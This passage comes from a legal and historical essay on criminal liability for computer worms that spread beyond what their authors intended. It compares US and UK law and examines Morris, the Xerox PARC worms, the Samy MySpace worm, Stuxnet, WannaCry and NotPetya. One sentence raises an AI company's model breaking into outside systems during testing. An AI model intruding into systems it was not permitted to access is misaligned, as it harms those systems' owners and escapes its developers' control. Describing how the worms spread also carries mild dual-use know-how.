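If Morris released his worm today, the findings that convicted him in 1990 would support a sentence of no more than one year. To raise the maximum to five years, prosecutors would have to prove that he was reckless. They would point out that he knew multiple copies could crash a machine and weakened his own safeguard anyway. He could reply that he believed one in seven was low enough, and if the jury believed him, the maximum could stay at one year.

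Prosecutors might also charge the ten-year offence. The Act now defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. They could argue that planting an unwanted program on a computer impairs the system's integrity, so anyone who intends a worm to spread also intends damage. If a court accepted this, the author's hope that the worm would run unnoticed would be a weak defence. But a court might reject the argument because many break-ins involve some unwanted change to the machine, which would leave little difference between the grades of offence.

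### Recklessness in Britain, intention in the treaty

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who does an act in relation to a computer, knowing the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. The original offence required intention. Parliament added recklessness in 2006, and the change took effect in England two years later. The maximum sentence is ten years for both mental states, so British judges have to reflect the difference between them when they sentence.

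Section 3 also differs from the American provision in being a conduct offence, so a person can be guilty even if no computer is impaired. Paragraph (a)(5) generally requires damage unless prosecutors charge an attempt. A British author who releases a worm while aware of an unjustified risk that it will clog other people's machines commits the crime on release, even if a bug stops the worm on the first day.

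In 2015 Parliament used the Serious Crime Act to add a more serious offence, section 3ZA, to the Computer Misuse Act. It covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to things like human welfare or the economy. Here too the person must know that the act is unauthorised and either intend the damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or creates a significant risk of loss of life, illness, injury or serious damage to national security.

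A British prosecutor who could prove neither intention nor recklessness could charge only the basic offence of unauthorised access, which carries up to two years in prison. Unforeseen damage could affect the sentence but, unlike in Morris's case, it would not make the offence a different crime.

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires less of its members. They must criminalise damaging computer data or seriously hindering a computer system "when committed intentionally". The treaty's official commentary leaves the meaning of "intentionally" to national law, and some legal systems extend it to results that a person foresaw and accepted. Members can also go further, as the United States and Britain have by punishing recklessness. The treaty separately requires members to criminalise intentional access without right, so a country that adopted only the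 minimum could still convict someone like Morris of breaking in, though perhaps not of crashing the machines.

### The choice behind the conviction

American courts can convict a worm's author for damage he did not intend if he intended to break into the computers. Morris chose to release a program that would do so, and that choice made him guilty of the damage that followed.

The reasoning fails without such a decision. Suppose a researcher builds a worm on an isolated network and a faulty connection lets it out. The researcher has not intentionally accessed anybody's computer, so (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) do not seem to apply, and (a)(5)(A) requires intentional damage. Careless containment may lead to a civil lawsuit, but it does not fit any of the three grades. The same difficulty arises when an AI company's model breaks into outside systems during tests.

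The 1994 student note says that the Supreme Court's refusal to hear Morris's appeal "sent a message of deterrence" to people who write malicious software, but also that such people are rarely caught. Dierks thought that better security would deter more abuse than prosecution could. He wrote that Morris's was the only successful prosecution in the Act's first six years, and the note makes a similar claim. Both probably missed less publicized cases, since the Sentencing Commission counted 174 people convicted under section 1030 between 1987 and 1996.

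Congress had asked the Commission whether the penalties for computer fraud and damage deterred anyone, and the Commission could not tell. It estimated that courts had sentenced only about 60 people for those two offences in almost nine years. It did not know how common the crimes had been before the guidelines, how many went undetected, or how many potential offenders knew the penalties. None of the 40 offenders it studied closely had received another federal sentence, but most had not been free long enough for this to mean much. About seven in eight had acted for money, and more than three-quarters had used a computer at work that they were authorised to use, so they are a poor guide to what might have deterred a graduate student running an experiment.

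## Three further worms that outran their authors: Xerox PARC, Samy and Stuxnet

A worm can run out of control even when its authors have permission to use every computer it reaches. This happened at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), several years before Morris released his worm. The centre had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, many of which sat idle at night. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe trying to make the idle machines work together on a single task. *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, an earlier version, is dated May 1980, so the accident probably happened before then.

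### An authorised experiment at Xerox PARC

The program consisted of segments, each running on a different computer. Every segment carried a number that set how many machines the worm should occupy. The segments regularly sent one another status reports, and if one sent no report for too long, the others treated it as failed and chose a machine to find a replacement. That machine contacted other computers one by one to check whether they were idle. An idle Alto normally ran a memory test, which sent back a reply that the computer was free. The segment on the searching machine then sent the Alto a request to restart over the network and load the worm's program.

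Nobody could seize control of an Alto from outside while it was running another program. The machine had to accept the worm's request to restart, so the worm did not break in. Users could take their computers back at any time by restarting them. Because the experiment depended on users' trust, Shoch and Hupp left out any code that could write to a local disk.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test its control mechanism. By morning, dozens of computers had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one, the worm soon took over the machine again, loaded its program and crashed it. They suspected that a copy of the worm had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that its start-up code no longer worked, but they never confirmed this.

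If they were right, the worm's size limit helped keep the failure going. A segment that crashed on arrival sent no status reports, so the worm remained below its intended size and kept trying new machines. The limit restricted the number of working segments but not the number of machines the worm could try. Like Morris's reinfection check, it worked only if the copies could communicate.

Stopping the worm machine by machine would have been difficult because nobody knew which machines still held working segments, and some were in locked rooms. But Shoch and Hupp had built in a special packet that told every running segment to stop. They sent it from a separate control program, and the worm stopped. It left 100 crashed machines that people had to restart in person.

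The kill switch worked because every copy was on a network the authors could reach. Morris had no such switch, and one that relied on network messages might have failed once sites began to disconnect.

Shoch and Hupp later identified other ways for a worm to grow by mistake. For example, a two-segment worm might have one segment at each end of a cable. If someone disconnects the middle, each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement, so there are two worms of two segments each once the cable is reconnected. They added more error checks and wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past set limits. After the initial tests their worms ran without trouble, one for more than a month.

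The accident doesn't appear to have been a crime, and probably wouldn't be one under the current CFAA, because the researchers had permission to use the machines and did not intend the crashes. At most, a threat of punishment could have made them more careful. They had already included the kill switch because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern" about losing control. The paper mentions no legal worries, and the need to keep borrowing colleagues' computers probably gave the researchers a stronger reason for care than the law did.

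### What Samy Kamkar expected

The growth of the MySpace worm of October 2005 also surprised its author, Samy Kamkar, a 19-year-old living in Los Angeles, but he had released it on other people's profiles without permission. When a MySpace user viewed an infected profile, the worm added Kamkar to the user's profile as a friend and "hero", then copied itself there to spread to the next visitor. SC Media's *MySpace superworm creator sentenced to probation, community service* describes it as probably the first self-spreading worm to use cross-site scripting, a technique that gets a website to deliver an attacker's code to other visitors' browsers.

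Writers Write's *Teen Hacks His Way to MySpace Popularity* quotes Kamkar's web page, where he explained soon afterwards that if five people viewed his profile he would gain five friends, and if five people viewed each of theirs he would gain 25 more. He joked that the maths became difficult after that. Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* quotes an interview in which he said that anyone could have worked out that the growth would be exponential, but "I just had no idea it would proliferate so quickly".

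He released the worm just after midnight on 4 October. He was surprised to receive about 200 friend requests in the first eight hours, and worried when the number passed 2,000 a few hours later. After 13 hours he had more than 2,500 new friends and another 6,400 requests. According to the most commonly cited figure, the worm had reached more than a million profiles after about 20 hours.

These numbers are close to what a worm would produce if it started with one profile and doubled every hour. The last column shows how much smaller the outbreak would have been if each doubling had taken two hours.

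| Hours after release | Reported | Doubling every hour | Doubling every two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 200 | 256 | 16 |
| 13 | about 8,900 | 8,192 | about 90 |
| 20 | more than 1,000,000 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

The numbers in Kamkar's own example grow similarly large, since multiplying by five each round takes the total past a million in the ninth. He could not easily know how long a round would last, because that depended on how often strangers looked at one another's profiles. He might have guessed that the rounds would be short, since MySpace had 9.5 billion page views that September. When he became worried at 2,000 requests, the worm had reached only about 0.2 percent of the profiles it would reach by the twentieth hour.

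Kamkar's account is unusually direct evidence of what a worm's author expected, although he gave it afterwards and nobody can check what he thought before the release. He spoke well before his guilty plea, when his website still offered the worm's code and links to Samy T-shirts, which a lawyer is unlikely to have advised. His admission that he had foreseen exponential growth is more convincing because it could have been used against him.

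TechSpot's *MySpace speaks about Samy Kamkar's sentencing* quotes MySpace's statement on the case. Kamkar pleaded guilty in Los Angeles Superior Court to a felony under section 502(c)(8) of the California Penal Code. The court sentenced him to three years of formal probation and 90 days of community service, ordered him to pay MySpace restitution, and restricted his computer use. SC Media adds that the restitution amount was not disclosed and that he could not use the Internet for personal reasons for an unspecified period.

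Section 502(c)(8) applies to anyone who knowingly introduces a "computer contaminant", a term that includes worms, into a computer or network. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show how many infections Kamkar expected, and his underestimate was no defence. The size of the outbreak may well have influenced the decision to prosecute and the sentence.

Kamkar told the hacking podcast Darknet Diaries that he "was never a malicious person at all". According to Techopedia, he learned from the worm's consequences that it was wrong to change something other people considered their own. If he had not understood that before the release, a well-publicised rule against altering strangers' profiles might have stopped him. A heavier penalty for infecting a million profiles probably would not have, because he did not expect to infect anywhere near that many.

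### The limits built into Stuxnet

Stuxnet's authors had far more time and money than Kamkar, and put several limiters into their worm. A Belarusian security company reported it in June 2010. The worm targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where it sabotaged the centrifuges that separate uranium isotopes. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) reported, based on accounts from people who had taken part, that the attacks were part of a secret American programme begun under President Bush.

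*W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis of the code by the security company Symantec, estimates that five to ten core developers might have worked on the worm for six months and would have needed a copy of the plant's control equipment for testing. The computers used to program such equipment are often kept off the Internet, so the worm also copied itself across local networks, onto USB drives and into project files for Siemens control software.

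| Limiter | Effect |
|---|---|
| Three infections per USB drive | The copy on a drive deleted itself after infecting three computers |
| A 21-day window | A computer infected new drives only while its own infection was less than 21 days old |
| An expiry date | The worm stopped infecting computers and drives after 24 June 2012 |
| A "do not infect" marker | The worm left a computer alone if it found a particular value in the Windows registry |
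| An equipment check | The payload acted only on a certain Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from two named manufacturers |

Falliere and colleagues inferred that the marker may have protected the Stuxnet authors' own machines. Even after finding the right equipment, the payload waited about 13 days while it recorded whether the frequency converters, which control motor speed, were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then briefly raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz, and about a month later dropped it to 2 hertz.

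By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. They connected through more than 40,000 Internet addresses in over 155 countries. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec could see only computers that contacted the worm's command servers. New infections in Iran had stopped appearing in Symantec's data by 22 August, probably because the country had blocked traffic to those servers.

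The limit of three infections per drive could slow the worm but not keep the outbreak small. Suppose each infected computer passes the worm to just one drive, and that drive infects three more computers. Starting from one machine, ten rounds produce more than 88,000 infections. Even if every round took the full 21 days, this would take only about seven months. The outbreak would die out only if each infected computer infected fewer than one other on average. The limit also had no effect on copying across local networks, and the expiry date was still two years away when the worm was discovered.

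Stuxnet's releases varied in reach for reasons outside the code. Symantec identified three attacks on the same organisation, in June 2009, March 2010 and May 2010. The March version accounted for 69 percent of the infections in Symantec's samples, although the May version was almost identical. Falliere and colleagues suggest that the March attack may have started in a department with weaker security, but they warn that the samples may be unrepresentative.

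### How the worm got out

The New York Times blamed Stuxnet's escape from Natanz on a programming error. In an interview reported in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), David Sanger, who wrote the newspaper's story, said the error let the worm infect an engineer's computer when he connected it to a centrifuge. The engineer later went online, and the worm began spreading worldwide because it failed to detect that it had left the plant. Sanger said he and his colleagues had first believed the worm was released outside the plant and got in, but they "had it backward".

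Symantec's evidence supports the earlier belief. Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through. Falliere and colleagues used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) identifies the five as outside contractors for Natanz. An insider had carried an earlier version into the plant on a USB drive. When the attackers began infecting contractors instead, the worm spread to the contractors' other customers, most likely on removable drives.

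This explanation requires no programming error and fits the code better. Falliere and colleagues found that the worm spread only between machines on the same local network or through things people carried, such as USB drives. An engineer would not have released it across the whole Internet just by going online, although private networks linking company offices could have carried it far.

The records don't completely rule out Sanger's account. A copy could have started at a contractor, entered Natanz and left again on an engineer's laptop, and its record would still begin with the contractor. Symantec's samples also covered only a fraction of the infected computers. But physical evidence supports the contractor route, while the reported error rests on what officials told a journalist. Officials might also have preferred to describe the escape as a mistake in the code rather than as a foreseeable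 result of infecting five companies.

### Whether the authors accepted the spread

Kaminska and colleagues consider it highly likely that the spread beyond Natanz was unintentional, because Stuxnet withheld its payload elsewhere. That evidence seems insufficient. Withholding the payload shows that the attackers did not want to damage other people's equipment, but they might still have been willing to infect other computers on the way to the target. Falliere and colleagues call the extra infections probable "unintentional side-effects", but also suggest that the attackers may have thought them necessary.

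The changes between versions suggest that the authors accepted a good deal of extra spread. An early version, which existed by 2007, could copy itself only through Siemens project files and stopped infecting in July 2009. Later versions could also use networks and USB drives. The March 2010 version exploited a Windows flaw that let the worm run as soon as someone viewed the contents of an infected drive, and in April the authors postponed the date on which copying to USB drives would end. Kaminska and colleagues also note that the attackers probably could have deleted the worm from computers outside the target but chose not to.

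The authors probably expected some infections elsewhere and accepted them in order to reach Natanz, which is close to what Bentham called oblique intention. The scale may have surprised them, since a secret operation gained nothing from 100,000 infected computers that security companies could examine. According to WGBH, American and Israeli officials met President Obama after learning of the escape, and he asked whether the code could damage computers elsewhere. The New York Times reports that he then accelerated the attacks.

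### Spread without much damage

Stuxnet's limits on its payload worked much better than its limits on copying. The oil company Chevron found the worm on its systems but suffered no damage, and Kaminska and colleagues report that the payload did not activate anywhere outside Natanz. Stuxnet's authors could test the equipment check on a copy of the plant's machinery, but they had no comparable way to predict how often contractors would share USB drives with other customers.

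Even the payload posed some risk to unrelated factories. Falliere and colleagues found a second, unfinished sabotage routine for a larger Siemens controller. In certain circumstances it would change three values in a numbered block of data that the worm was supposed to have created. If a factory happened to use a block with the same number, the change could have disrupted its controller. The researchers report no case of this.

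Kaminska and colleagues draw on a 2017 argument by Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin that cyber weapons are not "inherently indiscriminate". On this view, a weapon is discriminate if its users can direct it at chosen targets and it causes little harm to anyone else. Meeting both conditions requires detailed knowledge of the target and of the systems that depend on it. A self-spreading weapon must also copy itself without seriously disrupting other computers. Bellovin, Landau and Lin think the Morris worm would fail this test and Stuxnet would pass it easily.

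Their test measures harm rather than reach, so 100,000 infections count for little if the computers keep working. It leaves out the cost of finding and removing the worm, which fell on thousands of organisations that had nothing to do with Natanz. The three authors do discuss the later danger that other attackers may copy a weapon's methods once it becomes public. Aitel, a security researcher, objected to an earlier draft in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016) because its definition of cyber weapons covered tools for spying as well as for attack, and he thought the discussion of proliferation made the confusion worse. His objection doesn't undermine the example of Stuxnet, which was plainly built for sabotage. But Stuxnet shows only that a state with excellent intelligence and a replica of its target can confine the damage, and people like Morris and Kamkar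 had neither.

Criminal law was unlikely to deter people carrying out a secret programme on a president's orders. Kaminska and colleagues instead propose a non-binding norm under which states would review an operation's design before launch to make sure it would not cause indiscriminate damage. They argue that Stuxnet complied with this norm and that NotPetya, a later worm with a destructive payload, did not. Coding errors and negligence would be no excuse, so a state could breach the norm without wanting or foreseeing the damage, as under strict liability. The only penalty would be public criticism from other governments.

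## WannaCry: was it released before it was ready?

Morris, Kamkar and Stuxnet's developers all decided to release their worms, whatever they expected to happen, but WannaCry's developers may not have. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, combined with a worm that carried it from one Windows computer to the next. It spread around the world on 12 May 2017, and within weeks several researchers were arguing that it had got out by accident.

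### The outbreak of 12 May

The worm broke in through a flaw in the service that Windows uses to share files. The US National Security Agency had reportedly developed the method of attack, known as EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a patch. Each infected machine attacked every address on its local network. It also picked random addresses on the Internet and, when one answered, tried the addresses next to it.

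*WannaCry Aftershock* (Mackenzie, 2019), a report for the security company Sophos, says the worm infected more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018), says it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. It infected at least 37 of them, and others disconnected their computers as a precaution. The health service cancelled 6,912 appointments within a week, though it reported no harm to patients.

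A new copy first tried to contact a long, random-looking web address. If it got an answer, it exited; otherwise it went on to encrypt files and attack other machines. Nobody owned the address when the outbreak began, so every copy that looked for it carried on.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, obtained a sample that afternoon and registered the address. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) explains that he routinely registered such addresses to count infected machines and look for ways to control the malware. He learned only that evening that he had stopped the outbreak.

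*WannaCry*, by his employer, Kryptos Logic, uses visits to the address to estimate that the ransomware disrupted a few hundred thousand computers before the registration. It estimates that the worm then broke into another two to three million, but encrypted nothing on them because it found the address working. The familiar figure of 200,000 is therefore closer to the number of computers WannaCry damaged than to the number it reached.

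### Signs of haste

Ransomware operators need to know who has paid. According to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017), professional ransomware such as Cerber gives each victim a separate Bitcoin address, so that a payment identifies the computer to unlock. WannaCry used three addresses for all its victims. Paul Burbage, an analyst interviewed on KPBS (2017), noted that the operators also seemed to send unlocking codes by hand, and concluded that they had not expected the worm to spread so far. Wetzel (2017), in *What Is WannaCry?*, drew a similar conclusion from the three addresses and thought the outbreak "resulted from targeted attacks going horribly wrong".

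The operators earned little. Shields reports that about 330 victims had paid just over $140,000 by early August, roughly one payment for every 600 infected computers. Computer Weekly's *WannaCry an example of pseudo-ransomware, says McAfee* compares a similar total with the $325 million collected by another program, CryptoWall. In a WIRED article republished by Strategic Study India (2017), a Cisco researcher called WannaCry "a catastrophic failure" as a way of earning ransoms. But the low takings are poor evidence of what the authors planned, because Hutchins stopped the encryption on the first day. By 14 May, Check Point was also telling victims not to pay because nobody had reported getting files back.

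The dates are better evidence of haste. Shields attributes WannaCry to North Korean hackers, whom security companies call the Lazarus Group, and sets out when they could have built the worm. The table's information on the earlier attacks comes partly from Symantec, which investigated them.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Attackers use an early version of WannaCry against a single organisation |
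| 14 March | Microsoft issues the patch |
| 27 March | A second version begins to hit at least five organisations |
| Mid-April | The Shadow Brokers leak EternalBlue |
| 9 May | The security company RiskSense posts a rebuilt version of the exploit for legal testing |
| 10 to 12 May | Someone using a North Korean Internet address visits a RiskSense researcher's blog on each of the three days |
| 12 May | The version with the worm spreads worldwide |

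Another security company, BAE Systems, found that WannaCry's authors had probably copied part of the RiskSense code. If so, they had at most three days to add it, test the result and prepare for victims worldwide. Shields also notes that someone spent 156 minutes editing the ransom note for the second version but only four minutes for the third. The four minutes are weak evidence of haste by themselves, since the authors were reusing a note that already worked.

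The earlier attacks help explain the poor payment system. In February the attackers were already inside the victim's network and used stolen passwords to infect more than 100 computers within two minutes. The ransomware was almost the same as in May, but it could not spread by itself from one organisation to another. With so few victims, the operators could have matched payments to computers by hand. That became impractical once they added a worm, and they either hadn't thought of this or hadn't yet dealt with it when the worm got out.

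### Jake Williams's case for an escape

Jake Williams, founder of the security company Rendition InfoSec, argued in June 2017 that nobody had meant to release this version. In Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, he accepts that an author might want a way to stop a worm, but finds it incredible that any successful connection to the address would stop WannaCry. He expected a cryptographic check, in which each copy sends a challenge that only someone with the author's secret key can answer. Other malware authors, including North Koreans, had used such checks to keep researchers from taking control.

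Williams called WannaCry "version 0.0" and said he was "100 percent sure" that its authors never intended it to be in the wild. He thought it had probably jumped from an unpatched test machine to the public Internet. A commenter signing himself Vesselin Bontchev argued much the same under Schneier's *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea* (2017), citing several serious bugs and judging that the worm had "most likely escaped before it was ready".

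Such an escape would have been easy. SecurityWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Creators Make Rookie Mistake* quotes an estimate that more than 800,000 Windows machines exposed the file-sharing service to the Internet, and that up to 30 percent of them might be vulnerable. That would be about 240,000 machines, or one in every 18,000 of the Internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. A test machine trying ten random addresses a second would find a vulnerable one after about half an hour on average. EternalBlue often needed several attempts to work, but the worm could still have escaped within an afternoon if a test machine was connected to the wrong network.

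Most of Williams's evidence, however, shows that the worm was unfinished, not that it escaped by accident. Morris released an unfinished worm on purpose. WannaCry's developers might have hurried to release theirs after adding a powerful new exploit, because potential victims were installing the patch every day.

### Other explanations for the same flaws

Hutchins doubted that the web address was meant as a kill switch. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated system that may answer every web request, even those for addresses that don't exist. An answer from an unregistered address therefore suggests that the program is running in a sandbox, and malware authors sometimes make their programs exit at that point so that researchers can't see what the programs do. The malware Necurs tries five random addresses for this purpose. WannaCry used one fixed address, so when Hutchins registered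 it, every copy that could reach it exited as if it were in a sandbox.

Mackenzie and Kryptos Logic also favour this explanation. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds both accounts unsatisfactory because malware authors know that researchers quickly register any address they find. That objection applies equally to a kill switch and a sandbox test, so it suggests that WannaCry's developers were careless but doesn't show which of the two they intended.

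If the address was a kill switch, the authors' failure to use it is hard to reconcile with an accidental release. If they had registered it before testing, any copy that got onto the Internet would normally have found the address working and exited, while copies on an isolated test network would still have run. They also had several hours to register it during the outbreak before Hutchins did. He dates the start to about 8 a.m. Universal Time, or 9 a.m. in Britain, and he did not get back from lunch until about 2:30 p.m. The authors may not have noticed the outbreak, or may have feared that registering the address would identify them. But Morris at least tried to get a warning out, and there is no sign that WannaCry's authors did anything similar.

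According to SecurityWeek, Symantec found that WannaCry used only three Bitcoin addresses because of a bug. The worm was supposed to give each victim a unique address, but a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first, left every victim with one of the three.

That finding seems to solve a puzzle in McAfee's *Is WannaCry Really Ransomware?*, an analysis of how the program communicated with its operators. When a victim clicked a button to check a payment, the program sent the operators an identifying number for the computer and the Bitcoin address the victim was supposed to use. McAfee could find nothing that linked a payment to the number, and thought it odd that otherwise competent programmers had left this out. A unique Bitcoin address for each victim would have provided the link. The programmers probably designed a workable payment system but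 didn't test it properly.

Symantec also reported that the attackers released a corrected version soon after the first, and took this as a sign that the attackers mainly wanted money. If Symantec was right about who released it, they did so after seeing what the original had done. This counts against the idea that WannaCry was an experiment that escaped and horrified its developers, although criminals might also have tried to profit from an accidental release.

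Other parts of the operation worked. McAfee confirmed that the program could decrypt files if it received the right key, and that the operators' system was running and keeping track of victims. Shortly after the outbreak, the operators began telling victims to send the Bitcoin addresses they had paid from, apparently to match payments by hand. McAfee's limited tests never produced a key. Shields mentions anecdotal reports of victims who recovered their files, but only after sending the operators proof of payment. The operators may have reused a system from the smaller attacks, so its existence doesn't prove that they were ready for a large one.

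A more serious problem for Wetzel's theory of targeted attacks gone wrong is that the worm had a separate routine for attacking random addresses across the Internet, which is useless for singling out an organisation. Whoever wrote it wanted, at some stage, to infect strangers indiscriminately. Wetzel also took the operators' failure to touch the ransom money as a sign that they were frightened. But Shields reports that they moved it on 3 August. They had also left the proceeds of the second version until 20 July, even though that version attracted little attention in the spring.

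McAfee suggested that the ransom demand might have been a cover for disruption, and its chief scientist, Raj Samani, later described WannaCry as "pseudo-ransomware". That would explain the attackers' indifference to payments, but not why they corrected the payment bug. SC Media's *Breaking the mould* points out that the outbreak overshadowed news of a North Korean missile test on 14 May, and argues that North Korea would not have drawn attention away from its own announcement. The timing could also mean that North Korean hackers released the worm without planning to. It is weak evidence against North Korean involvement or for an unplanned release, because hackers trying to earn ransoms may not have known when the army planned to launch a missile.

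### How far the evidence goes

Some writers call WannaCry an accident without meaning that it escaped. An Errata Security post from January 2018, republished by Malware News, argues that worms are "always accidents" because nobody can predict their effects, even when somebody launches them intentionally. In this sense, WannaCry's creators could have chosen the release date and still been surprised by the result. LevelBlue's *North Korean Cyber-Attacks and Collateral Damage* describes three other attacks that spread out of control, two of them probably North Korean, so the same country's hackers may have previously misjudged how far their attacks would spread.

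The complaint against Park Jin Hyok, the programmer whom Shields accuses of belonging to the group, traces who wrote WannaCry and how it developed, but does not discuss whether anyone released it deliberately or how the first computer became infected. It charges Park with two conspiracies covering several years of hacking, and it had to show only probable cause.

Knowing how the first infection happened would help most in determining whether WannaCry was released deliberately. An early FBI alert, which Wetzel quotes, said that WannaCry entered networks through deceptive emails or compromised remote-access accounts. Either route would mean that somebody had sent it out. Hutchins doubted the email explanation on the first day because so many hospitals failed at once. If investigators instead traced the earliest infections to a machine the developers used for testing, Williams's theory would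 be much stronger.

There is good evidence that WannaCry was written hastily and tested poorly. It may plausibly have got out before its authors considered it finished, but nobody has established this, and Williams's claim to be completely sure goes well beyond what can be shown from the code. The worm may also have escaped without anyone deciding to release it, but the evidence for that is entirely circumstantial.

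### If it did escape from a test

Suppose Williams was right, and WannaCry's authors were running the worm on their own computers when it got out, planning to attack strangers' machines later.

The CFAA's damage offences fit these authors little better than they fit a researcher whose worm escapes from an isolated network. If the authors believed that their test machine was cut off from the Internet, they did not knowingly transmit anything or intentionally break into anyone's computer. Their plan to do so later doesn't change this, because criminal law generally requires the guilty intention to exist at the time of the act. For example, a man who plans to kill his neighbour next week but accidentally runs him over today has not committed murder.

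Details of the test could change the answer. If the authors knew that the machine was online and that the worm would attack random addresses, a jury could reasonably find that they transmitted it knowingly. If they ran the test on a computer they had hijacked, they had already intentionally broken into someone else's machine, and the reasoning behind Morris's conviction could make them responsible for the damage that followed. A hijacked test computer is a realistic possibility, since Shields describes the group using other people's compromised computers to control its malware.

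The authors would be easier to prosecute for building and testing the worm, which they chose to do, than for its escape. If two or more of them agreed to use it against other people's computers, and one took a step towards doing so, they were guilty of conspiracy under US law before the worm infected anyone. In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to write a program intending it to be used for hacking. An honest researcher whose test worm escaped through the same faulty connection would have committed neither crime, because both depend on what the program was for.

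The authors also made choices after the escape. Anyone who discovers that his ransomware is loose, and then bargains with victims or collects their money, may be guilty of extortion or fraud however the outbreak began. Doing nothing can sometimes also be a crime. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then did nothing about it. A British prosecutor might make the same argument against an author who knew that registering one web address would stop his worm and didn't register it, though the argument would be new for a computer crime.

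A separate penalty for careless testing would probably have done little to deter these authors, because they already intended to commit the more serious crime of releasing the worm on purpose. If Shields is right about who they were, they also worked for a government that was unlikely to hand them over.

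## NotPetya: an attack on Ukraine that reached Maersk and Merck

Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya was clearly released on purpose. On 27 June 2017, about six weeks after the WannaCry outbreak, attackers set it off on computers across Ukraine, and the same day it forced a cargo terminal in Los Angeles to close. It looked like ransomware but was a wiper, a program that permanently destroys data. The dispute is over whether the attackers meant to hit companies abroad, did not care whether they did, or were surprised that it spread so far.

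### The route out of Ukraine

The attack began with M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Its maker was one of only two companies supplying the tax software that Ukrainian businesses had to use, according to *Global cyberattack seems intent on havoc, not extortion* (Satter, Olsen and Bajak, 2017). Its customers included multinationals with offices in Ukraine.

The attackers broke into the maker's systems and hid a backdoor (a concealed way in) in the updates it sent to customers. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) reports that at least one of the firm's servers had not been updated since 2013, so breaking in was probably not hard. The pharmaceutical company Merck later investigated how the worm had reached it and found that the attackers had got into M.E.Doc before 14 April, according to findings quoted in the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Merck & Co.,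 Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). For more than ten weeks, the attackers could send instructions to customers' infected systems and collect information about them, disguising this traffic as routine checks for updates.

An M.E.Doc update on 22 June delivered NotPetya, and the attackers activated it five days later. It copied itself through each victim's internal network using stolen login details and EternalBlue, the leaked method of attack that WannaCry also used. Unlike WannaCry, it didn't try random addresses on the Internet. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, who profiled the attack for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, explain that it reached firms that didn't use M.E.Doc because they had private connections to infected networks.

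A multinational's internal network usually crosses borders, so one office in Ukraine could expose the whole company. Merck had a server there that checked for M.E.Doc updates automatically. Like Slammer, NotPetya spread too fast for anyone to stop it. It reached about 10,000 of Merck's machines around the world within 90 seconds of the first infection, about 20,000 within five minutes, and more than 40,000 in the end.

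### Maersk and Merck

The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc installed on a single server, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*, a column based on a WIRED investigation. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* places the installation in the company's Odessa offices. Maersk had not divided its network into separate parts, so the worm could spread through all of it.

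Maersk's worst loss was about 150 domain controllers, the servers that check who may log in to a Windows network. It had no backups of them. The company recovered because a power cut had disconnected one controller in Ghana just before the worm arrived.

Maersk staff kept cargo moving with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, though the Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July. At a port in Mumbai, several hundred containers piled up. Ships sailed as usual throughout, and business returned to normal after two weeks. Maersk first estimated its loss at $200 million to $300 million and later raised the lower figure to $250 million. It moved 130,000 fewer containers because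 of the attack, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Swings to Loss on Cyberattack, Oil Unit Charge*.

At Merck, the worm stopped production as well as office work. Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, lists four separate costs.

| Effect on Merck | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales lost in 2017 because it could not fill orders | $260 million |
| Manufacturing and repair costs in 2017, after $45 million from insurers | $285 million |
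| Further sales it expected to lose in 2018 | $200 million |
| Reduction in 2017 sales from borrowing doses of the vaccine Gardasil 9 | $125 million |

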